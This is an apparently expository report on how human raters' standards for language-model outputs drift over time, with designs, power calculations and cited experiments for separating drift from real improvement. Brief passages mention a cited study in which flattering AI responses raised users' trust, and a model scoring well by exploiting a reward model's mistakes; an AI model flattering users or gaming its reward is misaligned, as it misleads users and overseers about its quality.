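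Keswani and colleagues conclude that it is hard to tell from choices alone why a person changed, and they recommend asking people for their reasons. Li and colleagues similarly let participants explain, from the third survey onwards, why a rating differed by two or more points from what they had forecast earlier.

### Three signs of drift

The most familiar sign of drift is an average change in one direction. If 70 of 100 raters lower their score for a stored output and 30 raise it, independent errors are an unlikely cause. But changes that cancel out across raters or outputs don't show up in the average.

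An average can also move because raters have become less consistent. Suppose a rater would usually give an output 9 on a scale that ends at 10. If their errors are equally likely to be +1 or −1, their scores are 10 and 8, which average 9. If the errors grow to +2 and −2, the scores are 10 and 7, because nobody can give an 11, and the average falls to 8.5. In a second dataset, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of raters scored prompts 13.2 points less harmful, out of 100, than the more consistent half did. The less consistent raters may have been more permissive, but random answers would also pull scores towards the middle of the scale. (Choosing anchors by their first score can create a false shift too, as exam programmes have found.)

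Agreement that falls as the interval grows can reveal drift that the average hides. If each rater's standards wander independently, the variance of their changes grows with time:

variance of changes = 2 × SEM² + monthly drift variance × number of months

With an SEM of 1 point and a monthly drift variance of 0.1, the standard deviation of the changes is 1.45 after one month and 1.79 after twelve. With inconsistency alone, it would be 1.41 at both times. If an analyst measures agreement with an ordinary correlation, the test will miss a shift in which everyone becomes stricter by half a point, because the order and spacing of the scores stay the same. People who remember their answers after a day but not after a month will also agree with themselves less after a month, even if their standards haven't changed. Moods that last for days have a similar effect, but agreement should then level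 off, whereas it should keep falling if standards continue to drift.

Shifts that many raters share can reveal a change in taste even when the average score stays the same. To look for these shifts, a developer can randomly split the raters in half and calculate how much each half's scores changed for each stored output.

| Stored output | Average change, first half | Average change, second half |
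|---|---|---|
| Long answer 1 | −0.6 | −0.4 |
| Long answer 2 | −0.5 | −0.7 |
| Short answer 1 | +0.4 | +0.6 |
| Short answer 2 | +0.7 | +0.5 |

The overall average is zero in both halves, but both now rate the long answers lower. Independent errors would not produce the same pattern in two separate groups across many outputs. However, a shared shift may have a cause other than taste. A fact in one answer may have gone out of date, or a new screen layout may make long answers harder to read. The test also misses changes that differ from rater to rater.

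Detecting a change in one rater's taste takes far more data than detecting a change in the pool's. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* estimated how much each PRISM participant's ratings depended on features such as length, once from each random half of their conversations. The two estimates for the same person had an average correlation of only 0.021. Participants did differ in stable ways, but most had only about six conversations, and simulations with stable differences of the estimated size produced correlations just as low. A change in a rater's estimated liking for length between two samples this small is therefore mostly noise.

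### How many raters and anchors

The number of raters a developer needs depends on the size of the shift and on how much individual changes vary. For an 80% chance of detecting a real shift with the usual 5% significance test, the formula is

raters needed = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation of changes / shift)²

In the study of research ideas by Zhang and colleagues, the rating of the repeated idea rose by 0.44 points, and the reported interval implies a standard deviation of about 2.2. With one anchor per rater, detecting a shift of that size takes 7.84 × (2.2/0.44)² = 196 raters. The study had 63 participants, which gave it only about a 36% chance of detecting the shift. If the true shift were half as large, a developer would need four times as many raters, or 784.

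Several anchors per rater reduce the noise, but only the part that differs from one anchor to the next. A rater in a bad mood scores every anchor lower that day, and some raters really have shifted more than others. Suppose these shared influences have a standard deviation of 1.0 point. With *m* anchors per rater, the variance of a rater's average change is

1.0² + (2.2² − 1.0²)/*m*

The next table assumes that different raters score different anchors.

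| Anchors per rater | Standard deviation of a rater's average change | Raters needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.20 | 196 |
| 2 | 1.71 | 119 |
| 4 | 1.40 | 80 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 57 |
| 20 | 1.09 | 49 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 41 |

The first few anchors help most. Going from one to four reduces the number of raters needed by 116, while going from ten to twenty reduces it by only eight and doubles each rater's work. If all the errors were independent, only 20 raters would be needed with ten anchors, so a developer who ignores the shared part of the error will recruit too few people. Spreading the anchors over several days would reduce the effect of mood, but not the real differences between raters.

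When all raters score the same few anchors, they can also share errors, because an anchor that has gone out of fashion lowers everyone's scores. Suppose such changes have a standard deviation of 0.5 points between anchors. With only one anchor, the result has a standard error of at least 0.5, which is larger than the shift of 0.44. Detecting that shift with 80% power takes at least 11 anchors, however many people score them. With 20 anchors that everyone scores, it takes about 100 raters, twice as many as if each rater scored different anchors. This limit applies when the developer wants to know about outputs in general. If the question concerns only the stored outputs, the differences between them are part of what is being measured.

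### What a noisy anchor costs

A developer who subtracts the anchor's shift from the change in new outputs also adds its error. If the errors are independent, their variances add:

standard error of corrected change = √(standard error of raw change² + standard error of anchor shift²)

With standard errors of 0.20 for the raw change and 0.28 for the anchor, the corrected change has a standard error of 0.34. Its 95% interval extends 0.67 points either way, compared with 0.39 before the correction.

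If the errors were also independent in Zhang and colleagues' study, about 86% of the variance in the corrected result came from the single anchor. Four anchors per person would have narrowed the interval from about ±0.61 to ±0.42, assuming the same shared influences as in the table.

Subtraction also removes noise that the anchors and the new outputs share, such as a rater's bad mood in December. When the two standard errors are equal, the corrected interval is narrower than the raw one if the correlation between the errors is above 0.5. If the errors are independent, standards have moved by only 0.1 points, and the anchor's standard error is 0.28, the correction usually adds more error than it removes. The developer can't know in advance that the shift is so small, which is a reason to publish the raw change and the anchor's shift along with the corrected result.

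## Experiments that randomise order and exposure

A developer who only wants to know whether the outputs have improved can avoid the noise of an anchor by having old and new outputs rated together, as Graham and colleagues did with translations. Raters' standards may drift over the weeks it can take to score a large collection, so raters should see the outputs in random order, without knowing which model wrote each one. Any drift then affects old and new outputs alike. Researchers can also test whether outputs change raters' standards by randomising what people see before they judge.

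### Rating stored outputs in random order

Suppose a developer stores a year's outputs, and raters then take four weeks to score them. By the raters' first-week standards, outputs from the four quarters would average 6.0, 6.2, 6.4 and 6.6. But the raters become stricter by 0.2 points each week.

| Outputs from | First week's standards | Scored oldest first | Scored in random order |
|---|---|---|---|
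| January–March | 6.0 | 6.0 | 5.7 |
| April–June | 6.2 | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| July–September | 6.4 | 6.0 | 6.1 |
| October–December | 6.6 | 6.0 | 6.3 |

If the raters score one quarter's outputs each week, starting with the oldest, their growing strictness hides all the progress. If they score the outputs in random order, each week includes outputs from the whole year, so each quarter loses 0.3 points on average and the differences between quarters stay the same. The developer should also assign outputs to raters at random, because a strict rater who got mostly new outputs would make progress look smaller.

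The ratings also show how the raters changed during those four weeks. Each week's outputs are a random sample of the year's, so apart from chance, the fall in the weekly average from 6.3 to 5.7 must come from the raters. Nobody has to score the same output twice, so there is no risk of raters remembering their earlier scores.

The main drawback is delay, since a developer deciding in February whether to release a model can't wait until the following January for its ratings. Like the translation ratings, the results reflect the standards of one period and don't show whether standards changed before it. The scores also include any context effect, as in the speech tests.

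### Observer drift

Psychologists faced this problem in the 1970s, when they sent observers into homes and classrooms to record behaviour. If an observer counts fewer aggressive outbursts after a child's treatment than before it, the child may have improved, or the observer may have begun to overlook mild outbursts. Ellgring (1978), in *Comment to J. Rojahn*, asked how researchers could distinguish such "observer drifts" from changes in behaviour, and called for more evidence on how much drift to expect.

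*Effects of instructional set and experimental influence on observer reliability* describes a laboratory simulation of this work. Observers became much less reliable when they moved from training to collecting data, whether or not the experimenters had told them to expect checks. The group that had spot checks was more reliable on the days of the checks than just before and after. A 1973 study by Romanczyk and colleagues had similar results. According to Behaviorist Book Club's *Measuring the reliability of observational data*, a summary for behaviour analysts, announcing a check raises agreement between observers, so researchers should also check without warning.

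Researchers usually judged the quality of observations by how well two observers agreed. Kazdin (1977) argued in *Artifact, bias, and complexity of assessment* that agreement figures deserve trust only after researchers have removed the biases that can distort them, including observer drift. Drift can "fake high agreement", according to Behaviorist Book Club's summary of the review.

This can happen when the standards of people who work together drift in the same direction. Suppose two pairs of observers count the outbursts in one recording. In March all four count 20.

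| Observer | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Anna (first pair) | 20 | 14 |
| Ben (first pair) | 20 | 14 |
| Carla (second pair) | 20 | 20 |
| David (second pair) | 20 | 20 |

Anna and Ben have discussed their work and no longer count shouting. They agree perfectly in both months, even though their count has fallen by six. Comparing Anna's count with Carla's reveals the change. Kent and colleagues studied such comparisons in 1977, and Behaviorist Book Club's *Observer reliability as a function of circumstances of assessment* concludes that researchers should calculate agreement across independent pairs.

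That precaution fails if every pair drifts in the same direction. Raters may never meet, but many of them read text from the same few models every day. If they all tire of the same phrases, they will still agree. Even high agreement therefore can't show whether raters have drifted, however the developer chooses the pairs.

Stored recordings offer a better check. In *Good role models?*, a study of how parents brush their teeth, observers trained until their results closely matched those of earlier examiners, then coded videos. Other examiners later coded ten randomly chosen videos without seeing the first results. The comparison showed that the observer who coded brushing movements had drifted. *Assessing the inter- & intra-reliability of a customised volleyball performance analysis system*, by contrast, reports hardly any change over nine months of coding matches, although it cites an earlier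 study of athletes' behaviour that found drift within a week.

### When one kind of example becomes rare

Random order protects a comparison from drift but doesn't explain why people's judgments drift. One possible cause is a change in what they see. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) tested this by showing people 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asking them to decide whether each was blue.

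Levari and colleagues randomly assigned participants to two groups and had them judge whether dots were blue. In both groups, half of the first 200 dots came from the blue end of the range. That share stayed at 50% for one group, while for the other it fell in steps to 6% by the 351st dot and stayed there. The first group judged each colour at the end much as they had at the beginning. The second group began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue, and since the colours were the same, these people had widened their idea of blue.

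Only 21 people took part in that experiment, but Levari and colleagues found the same effect in several variations:

- It appeared in an experiment with 39 people, even though those who saw blue dots become rare knew in advance that this would happen. It also appeared when blue dots became rare suddenly instead of gradually.
- It reversed when blue dots became more common, so that people narrowed the category.
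- In an experiment with 48 people, threatening faces became rare for half of the participants, who began to see neutral faces as threats. The others did not.
- In another experiment, 84 people each reviewed 240 research proposals. For half of them, the share of unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%, and these people began to reject more of the ambiguous ones. For the others the share stayed at a third, and they did not.

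In another experiment, Levari and colleagues told some of the 91 participants to judge a colour the same way if they saw it again, and gave others the same instruction and a chance of a $10 bonus for consistency. Both groups still widened the category. The group given only the instruction differed more from the stable group than people with no instruction did, while the group offered money differed less.

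Raters of model outputs might react similarly. If seriously flawed answers become rare, raters may begin to call mediocre ones bad, and the share of "bad" ratings would fall more slowly than the share of bad answers. This could help explain why Chatbot Arena's voters rejected both answers more often, though nobody randomised what those voters had seen. Levari and colleagues' participants also made all their judgements in one sitting, so the change in their judgements could be a context effect that disappears by the next day, whereas a shift in standards over a year would have to last.

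The direction of the effect depends on feedback. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021), 60 people judged coloured dots online, and the analysis included 51 of them. Each person judged 600 dots with feedback after every answer and 600 without. In both conditions, the share of blue dots dropped from 50% to 10% after the first 200 dots. After the drop, people called more of the ambiguous dots blue when they had no feedback, as in earlier experiments, but fewer when they had it.

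Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice that they are saying "blue" less often and compensate, while people with feedback notice that most of their mistakes are now false alarms and so say it less. In a second experiment, with rounded and bumpy shapes, people who had feedback first did not widen the category even after the feedback stopped. They seemed to keep the narrower definition they had just learned.

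Many companies compare raters' scores with experts' and tell the raters about their mistakes. As bad answers become rare, these raters could become less likely to call a given answer bad, while volunteers who get no feedback become more likely to. A developer therefore can't assume that better outputs always make raters stricter.

### Learning from a biased model

People's judgements can also shift towards what they see. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, showed people sets of 12 faces for half a second each and asked whether the faces looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the sets were sadder, but fifty people answered "more sad" 53% of the time, and an image classifier trained on their answers did so 65% of the time.

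Another 50 people then judged 300 sets with this classifier. For each set they gave their own answer, saw the classifier's, and could then change theirs. The first answers matter here because people gave them before seeing the classifier's answer for that set. The share of "more sad" first answers rose from an average of 49.9% before people interacted with the classifier to 61.4% in the last block of trials. Among 50 people who saw other humans' answers instead, the share rose only from 50.6% to 51.5%, a difference that chance could explain.

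Glickman and Sharot recruited a new pool of people for each version of the experiment. The pools may have differed, so comparisons between versions are weaker than they would be under random assignment. They found that people picked up less of the classifier's bias when they believed its answers came from a human, so what people believe about AI may affect how much a model influences them.

Exposure can also make judgements more accurate. In another experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going to the right. Glickman and Sharot had each person work with three algorithms and varied the order. After working with one that overstated the answer by about 25 points, people overestimated by 2.7 points on average, compared with 0.6 at the start. After working with one that was always right, their average error fell from 15.0 points to 13.5. Similarly, raters who read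 many good answers may learn to notice mistakes, and a developer might want to keep that change in standards.

Seeing a model's outputs can influence people even if they don't work with the model. Glickman and Sharot asked participants which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager, before and after showing them pictures of financial managers from the image generator Stable Diffusion. White men appeared in 85% of the pictures. Participants chose a white man 32.4% of the time before seeing the pictures and 38.2% afterwards. In a comparison group that saw abstract patterns, the share went from 28.4% to 27.3%. Glickman and Sharot write that further research must establish how long such effects last.

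Levari's participants judged new examples against what they had recently seen, while Glickman and Sharot's participants came to make judgments like the model's. Raters who read a lot of model text could similarly become harder to impress or come to like the model's style. Neither paper's participants rated how good an answer was.

### A month with a warm or a cold model

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, asked people to rate a language model repeatedly. They made five versions of Llama-3.1-70B by adding a *steering vector*, a set of numbers that changes a model's internal activity, at different strengths. The warmest version joked, expressed feelings and tried to build a relationship, while the coldest was formal and distant.

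Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned 1,996 British adults to the five versions. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and after each conversation rated how engaging, likeable and helpful it was on scales from 0 to 100. In the first session, people found the two warm versions 11 points more engaging than the two cold ones. By the twentieth session, the difference was 4 points. Ratings of the warm versions had fallen by 0.17 points per session, and ratings of the cold ones had risen by 0.19. Averaging the warm and cold ratings together would have hidden both changes almost completely.

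With random assignment, a news story about AI or boredom with the rating form should affect all the groups about equally, so neither easily explains why ratings of one pair of versions fell relative to the other. Warm and cold versions received similar ratings for helpfulness, and that did not change significantly over the month, so people did not simply become less satisfied with warm models in every way.

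But we can't be sure that the participants' taste changed, because they did not rate the same conversations again. They used the same version of the model throughout, but had new conversations with it each day. A warm model's twentieth conversation with someone may repeat the jokes and expressions of sympathy from the first nineteen, and a person whose taste hadn't changed could find it less engaging. Each participant also rated only one version, so the results don't show whether a month with a warm model changes how people rate a cold one.

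In a separate study, Kirk and colleagues had 297 people rate stored conversations for how warm and coherent the model was and how much they liked it. But that study came before the month-long trial, so its ratings can't show how a month with one version changes taste. To test for such a change, they could have asked all five groups to rate the same stored answers, some warm and some cold, at the end of the month. If people who had used a warm version rated the stored warm answers lower than people who had used a cold one did, that would show that exposure had changed their taste.

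Kirk and colleagues also ran a study in which 1,506 people talked to a version for only one session. They did not randomly assign people to one study or the other, so comparing the studies doesn't reliably show the effect of repeated use.

*Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* describes a 2026 study by Cheng and colleagues in which flattering responses increased users' trust in AI models and their preference for them. As described there, the finding concerns how people judge the models that flatter them, and it doesn't show whether months of flattery would change their ratings of a stored, blunt answer.

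### When better outputs change the raters

These experiments make it plausible that better outputs cause part of the change in raters' standards. If so, an improvement affects ratings in two ways, and the rest of the shift in standards has other causes:

better outputs → higher ratings

better outputs → stricter raters → lower ratings

other changes, such as better rival products → stricter raters → lower ratings

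The first line is the *direct effect* of the outputs, which is how much ratings would change if raters' standards stayed fixed. The second is the *mediated effect*, which works through changes in those standards. The two add up to the total effect of the improvement.

An experiment can measure both the change in raters' taste and the change in outputs. Suppose a developer finishes a new model in July and randomly assigns half its raters to work with that model's outputs from then on, while the others continue with the old model's. In December, all the raters score the same mixture of stored old and new outputs.

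| | Old outputs | New outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Raters who worked with the old model | 5.9 | 7.1 |
| Raters who worked with the new model | 5.4 | 6.6 |

In January, the old outputs scored 6.0. Raters who never worked with the new model became stricter by 0.1, so that part of the shift has causes other than exposure to the new model. Raters who did work with it became stricter by a further 0.5, which is the mediated effect. Both groups score the new outputs 1.2 points higher than the old ones, which is the direct effect.

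The total effect is therefore 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.7 points. Raters who are used to the new model give its outputs 6.6, and without the new model they would have given the old outputs 5.9.

A developer needs the direct effect of 1.2 to tell whether the new outputs are better by a constant standard. The exam correction already provides it by adding back the whole shift of 0.6, whatever caused it. Predicting how satisfied people will be once they are used to the new model requires the total effect of 0.7. If the next release improves the outputs by another 1.2 points and people adapt in the same way, ratings will again end up only 0.7 higher than they would have been without it. The rise in the ordinary ratings, from 6.0 to 6.6, measures neither effect, because it also includes the 0.1 points due to other causes.

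In this example, both groups see the same gap between old and new outputs. If raters who had worked with the new model saw a gap of 1.5 and the others saw a gap of 1.2, the direct effect would depend on whose standards the developer used, just as the split between raters and outputs depended on the order of the calculation.

Ordinary logs can't replace random assignment, because people choose how much they use language models. Raters who use them every day may have been easier to please from the start, which could be why they became daily users. Their ratings could then be higher than those of raters who rarely use the models, even if using the models had made them stricter.

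### What randomised exposure requires

The comparison group must not get the same exposure in daily life, which is difficult to ensure even in a short trial. In the year before Kirk and colleagues' experiment began, 33% of the participants had used AI for company or emotional support. In the PRISM-X study, almost everyone who returned in 2025 had used a language model. People who avoid the models still encounter their phrases, which increasingly appear in everyday conversation, according to Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine.

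Spillover can make a large effect look small. Suppose reading 20 model answers a day lowers people's ratings by 0.3 points, and reading another 40 lowers them by only 0.1 more. If everyone in a trial already reads 20 a day and the researchers give half of them another 40, the measured effect will be only 0.1 points, because the group with the extra answers has become stricter by 0.4 points and the comparison group by 0.3.

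The amount of exposure must also be realistic. In Levari and colleagues' first experiment, the share of blue dots fell from 50% to 6% within about 150 dots, while the quality of model outputs changes over months. Kirk and colleagues' participants talked to their version for 100 to 200 minutes over the twenty sessions, far less time than someone who uses a model at work would spend with it in a year. A short trial with a strong contrast can show that an effect is possible, but not how large it is among ordinary raters.

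Raters may also influence one another. If half of a team works with a new model and tells the rest what to look for, the whole team's taste may change. The developer can avoid this by assigning whole teams at random. Because the tastes of people who work together may drift together, the analysis should treat teams rather than individuals as the independent units. The experiment therefore needs many teams.

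The ideal comparison group would stay unexposed to language models for years, but such a group is now hard to find. Few people would agree to avoid models for that long, and those who did would probably differ from other raters in their attitude to technology. People who have never used a model probably differ in the same way, and even they have read news articles and emails that a model helped to write. A company can still randomise which model its raters work with, or when they start using a new one. This measures the effect of working with one model rather than another, or of starting sooner, but not the effect of the years both groups have already spent reading model text.

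## Combining frozen outputs with returning and new raters

A company can't keep its raters from encountering language models, but it can decide who scores which outputs and when. If it has both returning and new raters score the same stored outputs, it can compare their scores to break a shift in standards into smaller parts than it could with a frozen set or a panel alone.

### One archive, two dates, two groups of raters

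In January, a company saves a set of outputs and randomly splits it in half. It hires raters who are new to the work and has each score one half, chosen at random. In December, the returning raters and a group of newly hired raters score both halves. Both groups also score new outputs, which are mixed in random order with the old ones and shown without dates or model names.

| December raters | Archive in January | Archive in December | Shift | New outputs |
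|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returning, on the half they had scored | 6.0 | 5.4 | −0.6 | 6.7 |
| Returning, on the other half | 6.0 | 5.5 | −0.5 | 6.7 |
| New | 6.0 | 5.7 | −0.3 | 6.9 |

The January figure for the half that a returning rater had not seen comes from the returning raters who scored that half in January. The figure for new raters is the average across everyone who took part in January.

Returning raters scored the familiar half 0.1 lower than the unfamiliar half on the same day, so the net effect of repetition is −0.1. Boredom with a familiar answer may lower its score, while remembering the old score may hold it steady.

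On outputs that neither group had seen, the shift was 0.2 more negative for returning raters than for new ones. This gap combines the effect of tenure with any difference between the two entry cohorts. The new raters' shift of −0.3 combines the change over calendar time with any difference in who was hired.

Part of the −0.3 may be a context effect from December's better outputs. Sessions with only the January mix would remove that effect. If it is equal in all three rows, it cancels out of the −0.1 and the −0.2. Such effects seem weak from one vote to the next on Chatbot Arena, where Chen and colleagues found that voters were no more likely to reject both answers after a pair that contained a stronger model.

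Raters should also not know what the company expects to find. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, the annotators labelled a second batch after the analysis of the first. If the analysis had influenced them, the second batch would have shown results missing from the first. For one annotator, three of the results appeared in the first batch alone, but one appeared only in the second.

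The company should convert the new outputs' scores to January's standards using the shift on unfamiliar outputs, since nobody has seen the new ones before. The converted score is 6.7 + 0.5 = 7.2 for returning raters and 6.9 + 0.3 = 7.2 for new raters. If the two results differed by more than chance could explain, at least one group's standards would have shifted differently for new outputs than for old ones. Agreement is weaker evidence that the shifts were the same, because both groups could have changed their minds about a new feature in the same way.

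The comparisons with new raters need many people, because new raters have no January scores and so individual differences in severity don't cancel. If severity has a standard deviation of 1 point, comparing 100 new raters with 100 January raters gives a standard error of at least 0.14, and the shift of −0.3 is only about twice that. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take 800 people in each group. Estimating the repetition effect takes far fewer people, because each returning rater scores both halves.

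### Higher expectations or different recruits

Three simple explanations fit the shifts on unfamiliar outputs exactly.

| Assumption | Tenure | Date | Entry cohort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both years' recruits are alike | −0.2 | −0.3 | 0 |
| Experience has no effect | 0 | −0.5 | +0.2 |
| Expectations have not changed | −0.5 | 0 | −0.3 |

Developmental psychologists have long used the same three comparisons. Warner Schaie proposed a family of "sequential" designs in a 1965 paper, *A general model for the study of developmental problems*. Masche and van Dulmen (2004), in *Advances in disentangling age, cohort, and time effects*, explain that his "most efficient design" needs only two dates. Researchers compare people of different ages on one day, people of the same age on different days, and one birth cohort as it grows older. For raters, the first comparison corresponds to the gap between returning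 and new raters in December, the second to the gap between January's newcomers and December's, and the third to the change in returning raters.

Schaie also offered rules for deciding whether age, date or cohort was responsible, but Masche and van Dulmen report that a later analysis proved the rules wrong. When researchers have no theory to test, Masche and van Dulmen recommend the explanation with the fewest causes. That doesn't help here, because each row of the table has two causes.

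They also suggest measuring the factors that age, date and cohort stand in for. In their data, from interviews with 6,105 Germans aged 13 to 29 in 1991 and 1996, older participants received less emotional help from their parents, partly because some had left home. A company could record how many outputs each rater has scored and how much they use language models elsewhere, then check whether these explain the differences between groups.

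The usual way to defend the first row is to keep recruitment fixed, with the same agencies, pay, screening test and training. The company can also weight the new raters to match January's in age, education and first language. It should not match them on current use of language models. If people use the models more in December than in January, that may be one reason their expectations have risen, and matching would remove part of the change the company wants to measure. Matching also cannot correct for traits that nobody recorded.

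Salthouse (2014) relies on new recruits being comparable to earlier ones in research on memory. In one project, people born in 1949 took memory tests in 1989 and again in 1994, and their average rose from 56.41 to 58.49. But among people born that year who were taking the tests for the first time, those tested in 1994 scored 1.26 points lower than those tested in 1989. If those two groups were comparable, earlier experience with the tests raised the returning group's 1994 average by about 3.3 points, enough to hide a decline. In his own project, Salthouse recruits people in a similar way every year and adjusts for their scores on standard tests.

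He also adjusts for who returns by adding the returning group's initial advantage over the whole first sample to the newcomers' score. The company does the equivalent by measuring each group's shift from that group's own January figure. Either adjustment removes a lasting difference in severity between raters who stay and raters who leave, but doesn't correct for the two groups changing differently over time.

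Random assignment can separate the possible causes of the −0.3, which more raters or further rounds of rating cannot do. Suppose the company recruits 200 people in January and chooses 100 at random to start in December instead. The two groups then differ only by chance, so the −0.3 comes from the date and the −0.2 from tenure. However, the company has to keep the waiting group available for eleven months, and those who take other jobs may differ from those who wait.

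Randomly delaying some people's first ratings follows the logic of a design that Solomon published in 1949 to find out whether testing people before a treatment changes how well the treatment works. As Campbell and Stanley describe in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research*, he assigned people at random to four groups. Two groups took a test at the start and two did not. One group from each pair then received the treatment, and all four took the final test.

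For raters, the treatment could be several months of work with a new model, and the tests could be scoring the archive.

| Archive's average in December | Worked with the new model | Worked with the old model |
|---|---|---|
| Scored the archive in January | 5.5 | 5.8 |
| Did not score it in January | 5.4 | 5.9 |

Here the new model makes raters stricter by 0.5 if they had not scored the archive before, but by only 0.3 if they had. Perhaps scoring it in January fixed a standard in their minds. A company that studied only returning raters would underestimate how much the new model changes other raters. Solomon also found that a test at the start made experimental spelling training less effective. Campbell and Stanley warn that using four groups takes more than twice the effort of a simple experiment without the first test, and that the extra information may not be worth it.

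### Returning and new voters on Chatbot Arena

Chen and colleagues made some of the same comparisons with votes on unchanged models. The table gives the monthly rise in "both are bad" votes for the same pair of models, so higher numbers mean stricter voters.

| Comparison | Rise per month, in percentage points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Same voter over time | 1.90 | 0.13 |
| Same voter, same pair of models | 2.30 | 0.68 |
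| First recorded votes, by month of arrival | 1.25 | 0.13 |

Voters became stricter, and newcomers were stricter the later they arrived, so neither turnover nor experience on the site can explain the whole rise. The difference between the first and last rows, 0.65 points a month, would correspond to tenure plus differences between entry cohorts.

That subtraction is only rough, because the rows describe different people. The 24,508 voters in the first row are 6% of all voters but cast 29% of the votes on unchanged pairs. Some "newcomers" may be old voters using a new network address. Later arrivals may also differ from earlier ones, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge.

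Chen and colleagues could partly separate experience from date by counting votes instead of months. Two people who joined on the same day may have cast 5 and 500 votes by the end of the year. When they adjusted for the number of earlier votes, the rise within voters was 1.50 points a month instead of 1.90. But people choose how often they vote, and they may vote more when they are dissatisfied. A company could avoid this problem by randomly assigning some raters 50 outputs a month and others 200.

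The gap between new and experienced participants can change over time. Krueger, Mas and Niu (2017), in *The Evolution of Rotation Group Bias*, compared households at different stages of their rotation through the US Current Population Survey. The households at each stage should represent the country. Unemployment estimates from households at early stages had risen sharply relative to estimates from households at later stages. The gap widened abruptly after the survey was redesigned in 1994, and rising nonresponse probably contributed. A company that finds a gap of 0.2 points between returning and new raters should measure it again each time it collects ratings, especially after changing the rating form or losing many raters.

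### Testing for a change of taste

So far, the calculations have treated all stored outputs alike. To look for a taste shift, an analyst can let the shift depend on an output's features:

shift for one output = *s* + *b*₁·length + *b*₂·formatting + *b*₃·tone

The analyst measures each feature relative to the archive's average, so *s* is the shift for a typical output. In a pure leniency shift, all three *b*s are zero. Suppose that for returning raters *s* is −0.5 and *b*₁ is −0.2 for every extra 100 words, while the other two *b*s are zero. An answer 200 words longer than average then loses 0.9 points, and one 200 words shorter loses 0.1.

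| Shift on outputs new to the rater | 200 words longer than average | 200 words shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Returning raters | −0.9 | −0.1 |
| New raters | −0.3 | −0.3 |

The new raters are stricter than January's raters by the same amount for long and short answers. Only returning raters have come to dislike long answers, perhaps because they have read so many. The company might respond by rotating its raters, since shortening the answers could disappoint users who haven't tired of long ones.

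Psychometricians call it *differential rater functioning* when a rater is more severe towards some kinds of items or people than others. *Rating the Raters* (2026) tested for this in nine language models that judged hate speech, checking whether each model's severity, compared with that of human raters, depended on which of ten survey questions it was answering. It did in 30 of the 90 combinations of model and question, so a single correction for each model's overall severity would have been wrong for many questions.

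Because the outputs are stored, long answers can't have become more informative between January and December, as they could in an ordinary log. But length may still correlate with another feature. If the longer answers in the archive also contain more hedging, and raters have tired of hedging, *b*₁ will be negative even if raters don't mind length. To separate the two effects, the company can store edited versions of the same answer, such as one with less hedging and one with fewer words, and show each rater only one version.

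If the archive's longest answer has 600 words, applying *b*₁ to a 1,500-word answer assumes that the same trend continues past 600 words. The archive provides no trend to extend for a feature it lacks, such as an interactive chart, but the company can still state a range. If opinions of charts may have moved by up to 0.3 points in either direction beyond the general shift, the new outputs' corrected average is between 6.9 and 7.5 instead of exactly 7.2.

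### A stand-in for January's raters

A statistical model can stand in for raters who never saw the new outputs. The developer fits it to the January ratings, stores it unchanged, and in December uses it to predict what January's raters would have given the new outputs:

shift on new outputs = actual December average − predicted January average

In the earlier example of cited sources, a perfect stand-in would predict 6.9. The December raters gave 6.6, so the shift is −0.3. This calculation assumes that patterns in ratings of old outputs also hold for new ones. Suppose the stand-in captures only two thirds of the difference in quality between old and new outputs. Its prediction then rises by 0.6 instead of 0.9, from 6.0 to 6.6. That matches the December ratings, so the raters seem not to have changed.

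The prediction can also be too high. If the developer trained the new language model to score highly on a reward model fitted to the January ratings, its outputs may score well partly because of that reward model's mistakes. A stand-in fitted to the same ratings is likely to share some of those mistakes.

The developer can test part of this assumption by leaving January's newest model out of the fitting, predicting its ratings, and comparing the predictions with the actual ratings. Large errors would show that the stand-in doesn't extend well to newer outputs. Small errors would be reassuring, but next December's outputs may differ more from those used in the fitting.

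Zheng (2026), in *Do Reviewers Still Reward Lexical Complexity?*, used language models as a different kind of stand-in to study papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. Human reviewers had scored 32,638 submissions between 2018 and 2025, each in its own year. In early 2025, other researchers had used one family of language models and one prompt to generate 81,850 reviews of submissions from all those years, so the standards in these reviews were the same for every year's papers.

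Zheng measured the association between the use of long, non-technical words in an abstract and its score. In 2018, abstracts that used one standard deviation more of these words had human scores 0.142 standard deviations higher. By 2025 the association was −0.015. For machine scores, it was 0.080 in 2018 and 0.082 in 2025. Zheng concludes that human reviewers had stopped rewarding elaborate wording as language models made it easy to produce.

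The divergence is unlikely to be due to chance. Zheng repeated the analysis with 40 random lists of ordinary words, and none produced a fall as large. Developers who test many features for a taste shift could run the same check with random features. The timing is less clear, because the human figure had already dropped to 0.018 in 2020 and then recovered to 0.080 in 2022.

A more serious difficulty is that papers with elaborate wording may have changed in ways that affected reviewers' scores but not the machine's. Suppose weak papers increasingly came with polished, wordy abstracts. Reviewers who recognised the weak ideas would score these papers low, so long words would lose their association with high scores even if reviewers liked them as much as before. If the machine failed to detect the weak ideas, its scores would show no such change. Zheng assumes only that a change in the papers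 moves both associations in the same direction, but subtracting one trend from the other gives the right size for the change in taste only if the papers move both associations equally. The random word lists don't test this, because random words had no reason to become more common in weak papers.

Zheng's machine also can't fill the missing cell, which is how the reviewers of 2018 would have scored a paper from 2025, because nobody fitted it to the 2018 reviews. Zheng put each year's scores on a common scale, which removes any shift in leniency. Different people reviewed in different years, so the change may be drift in reviewers' taste or turnover among them.

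### Replacing stored outputs

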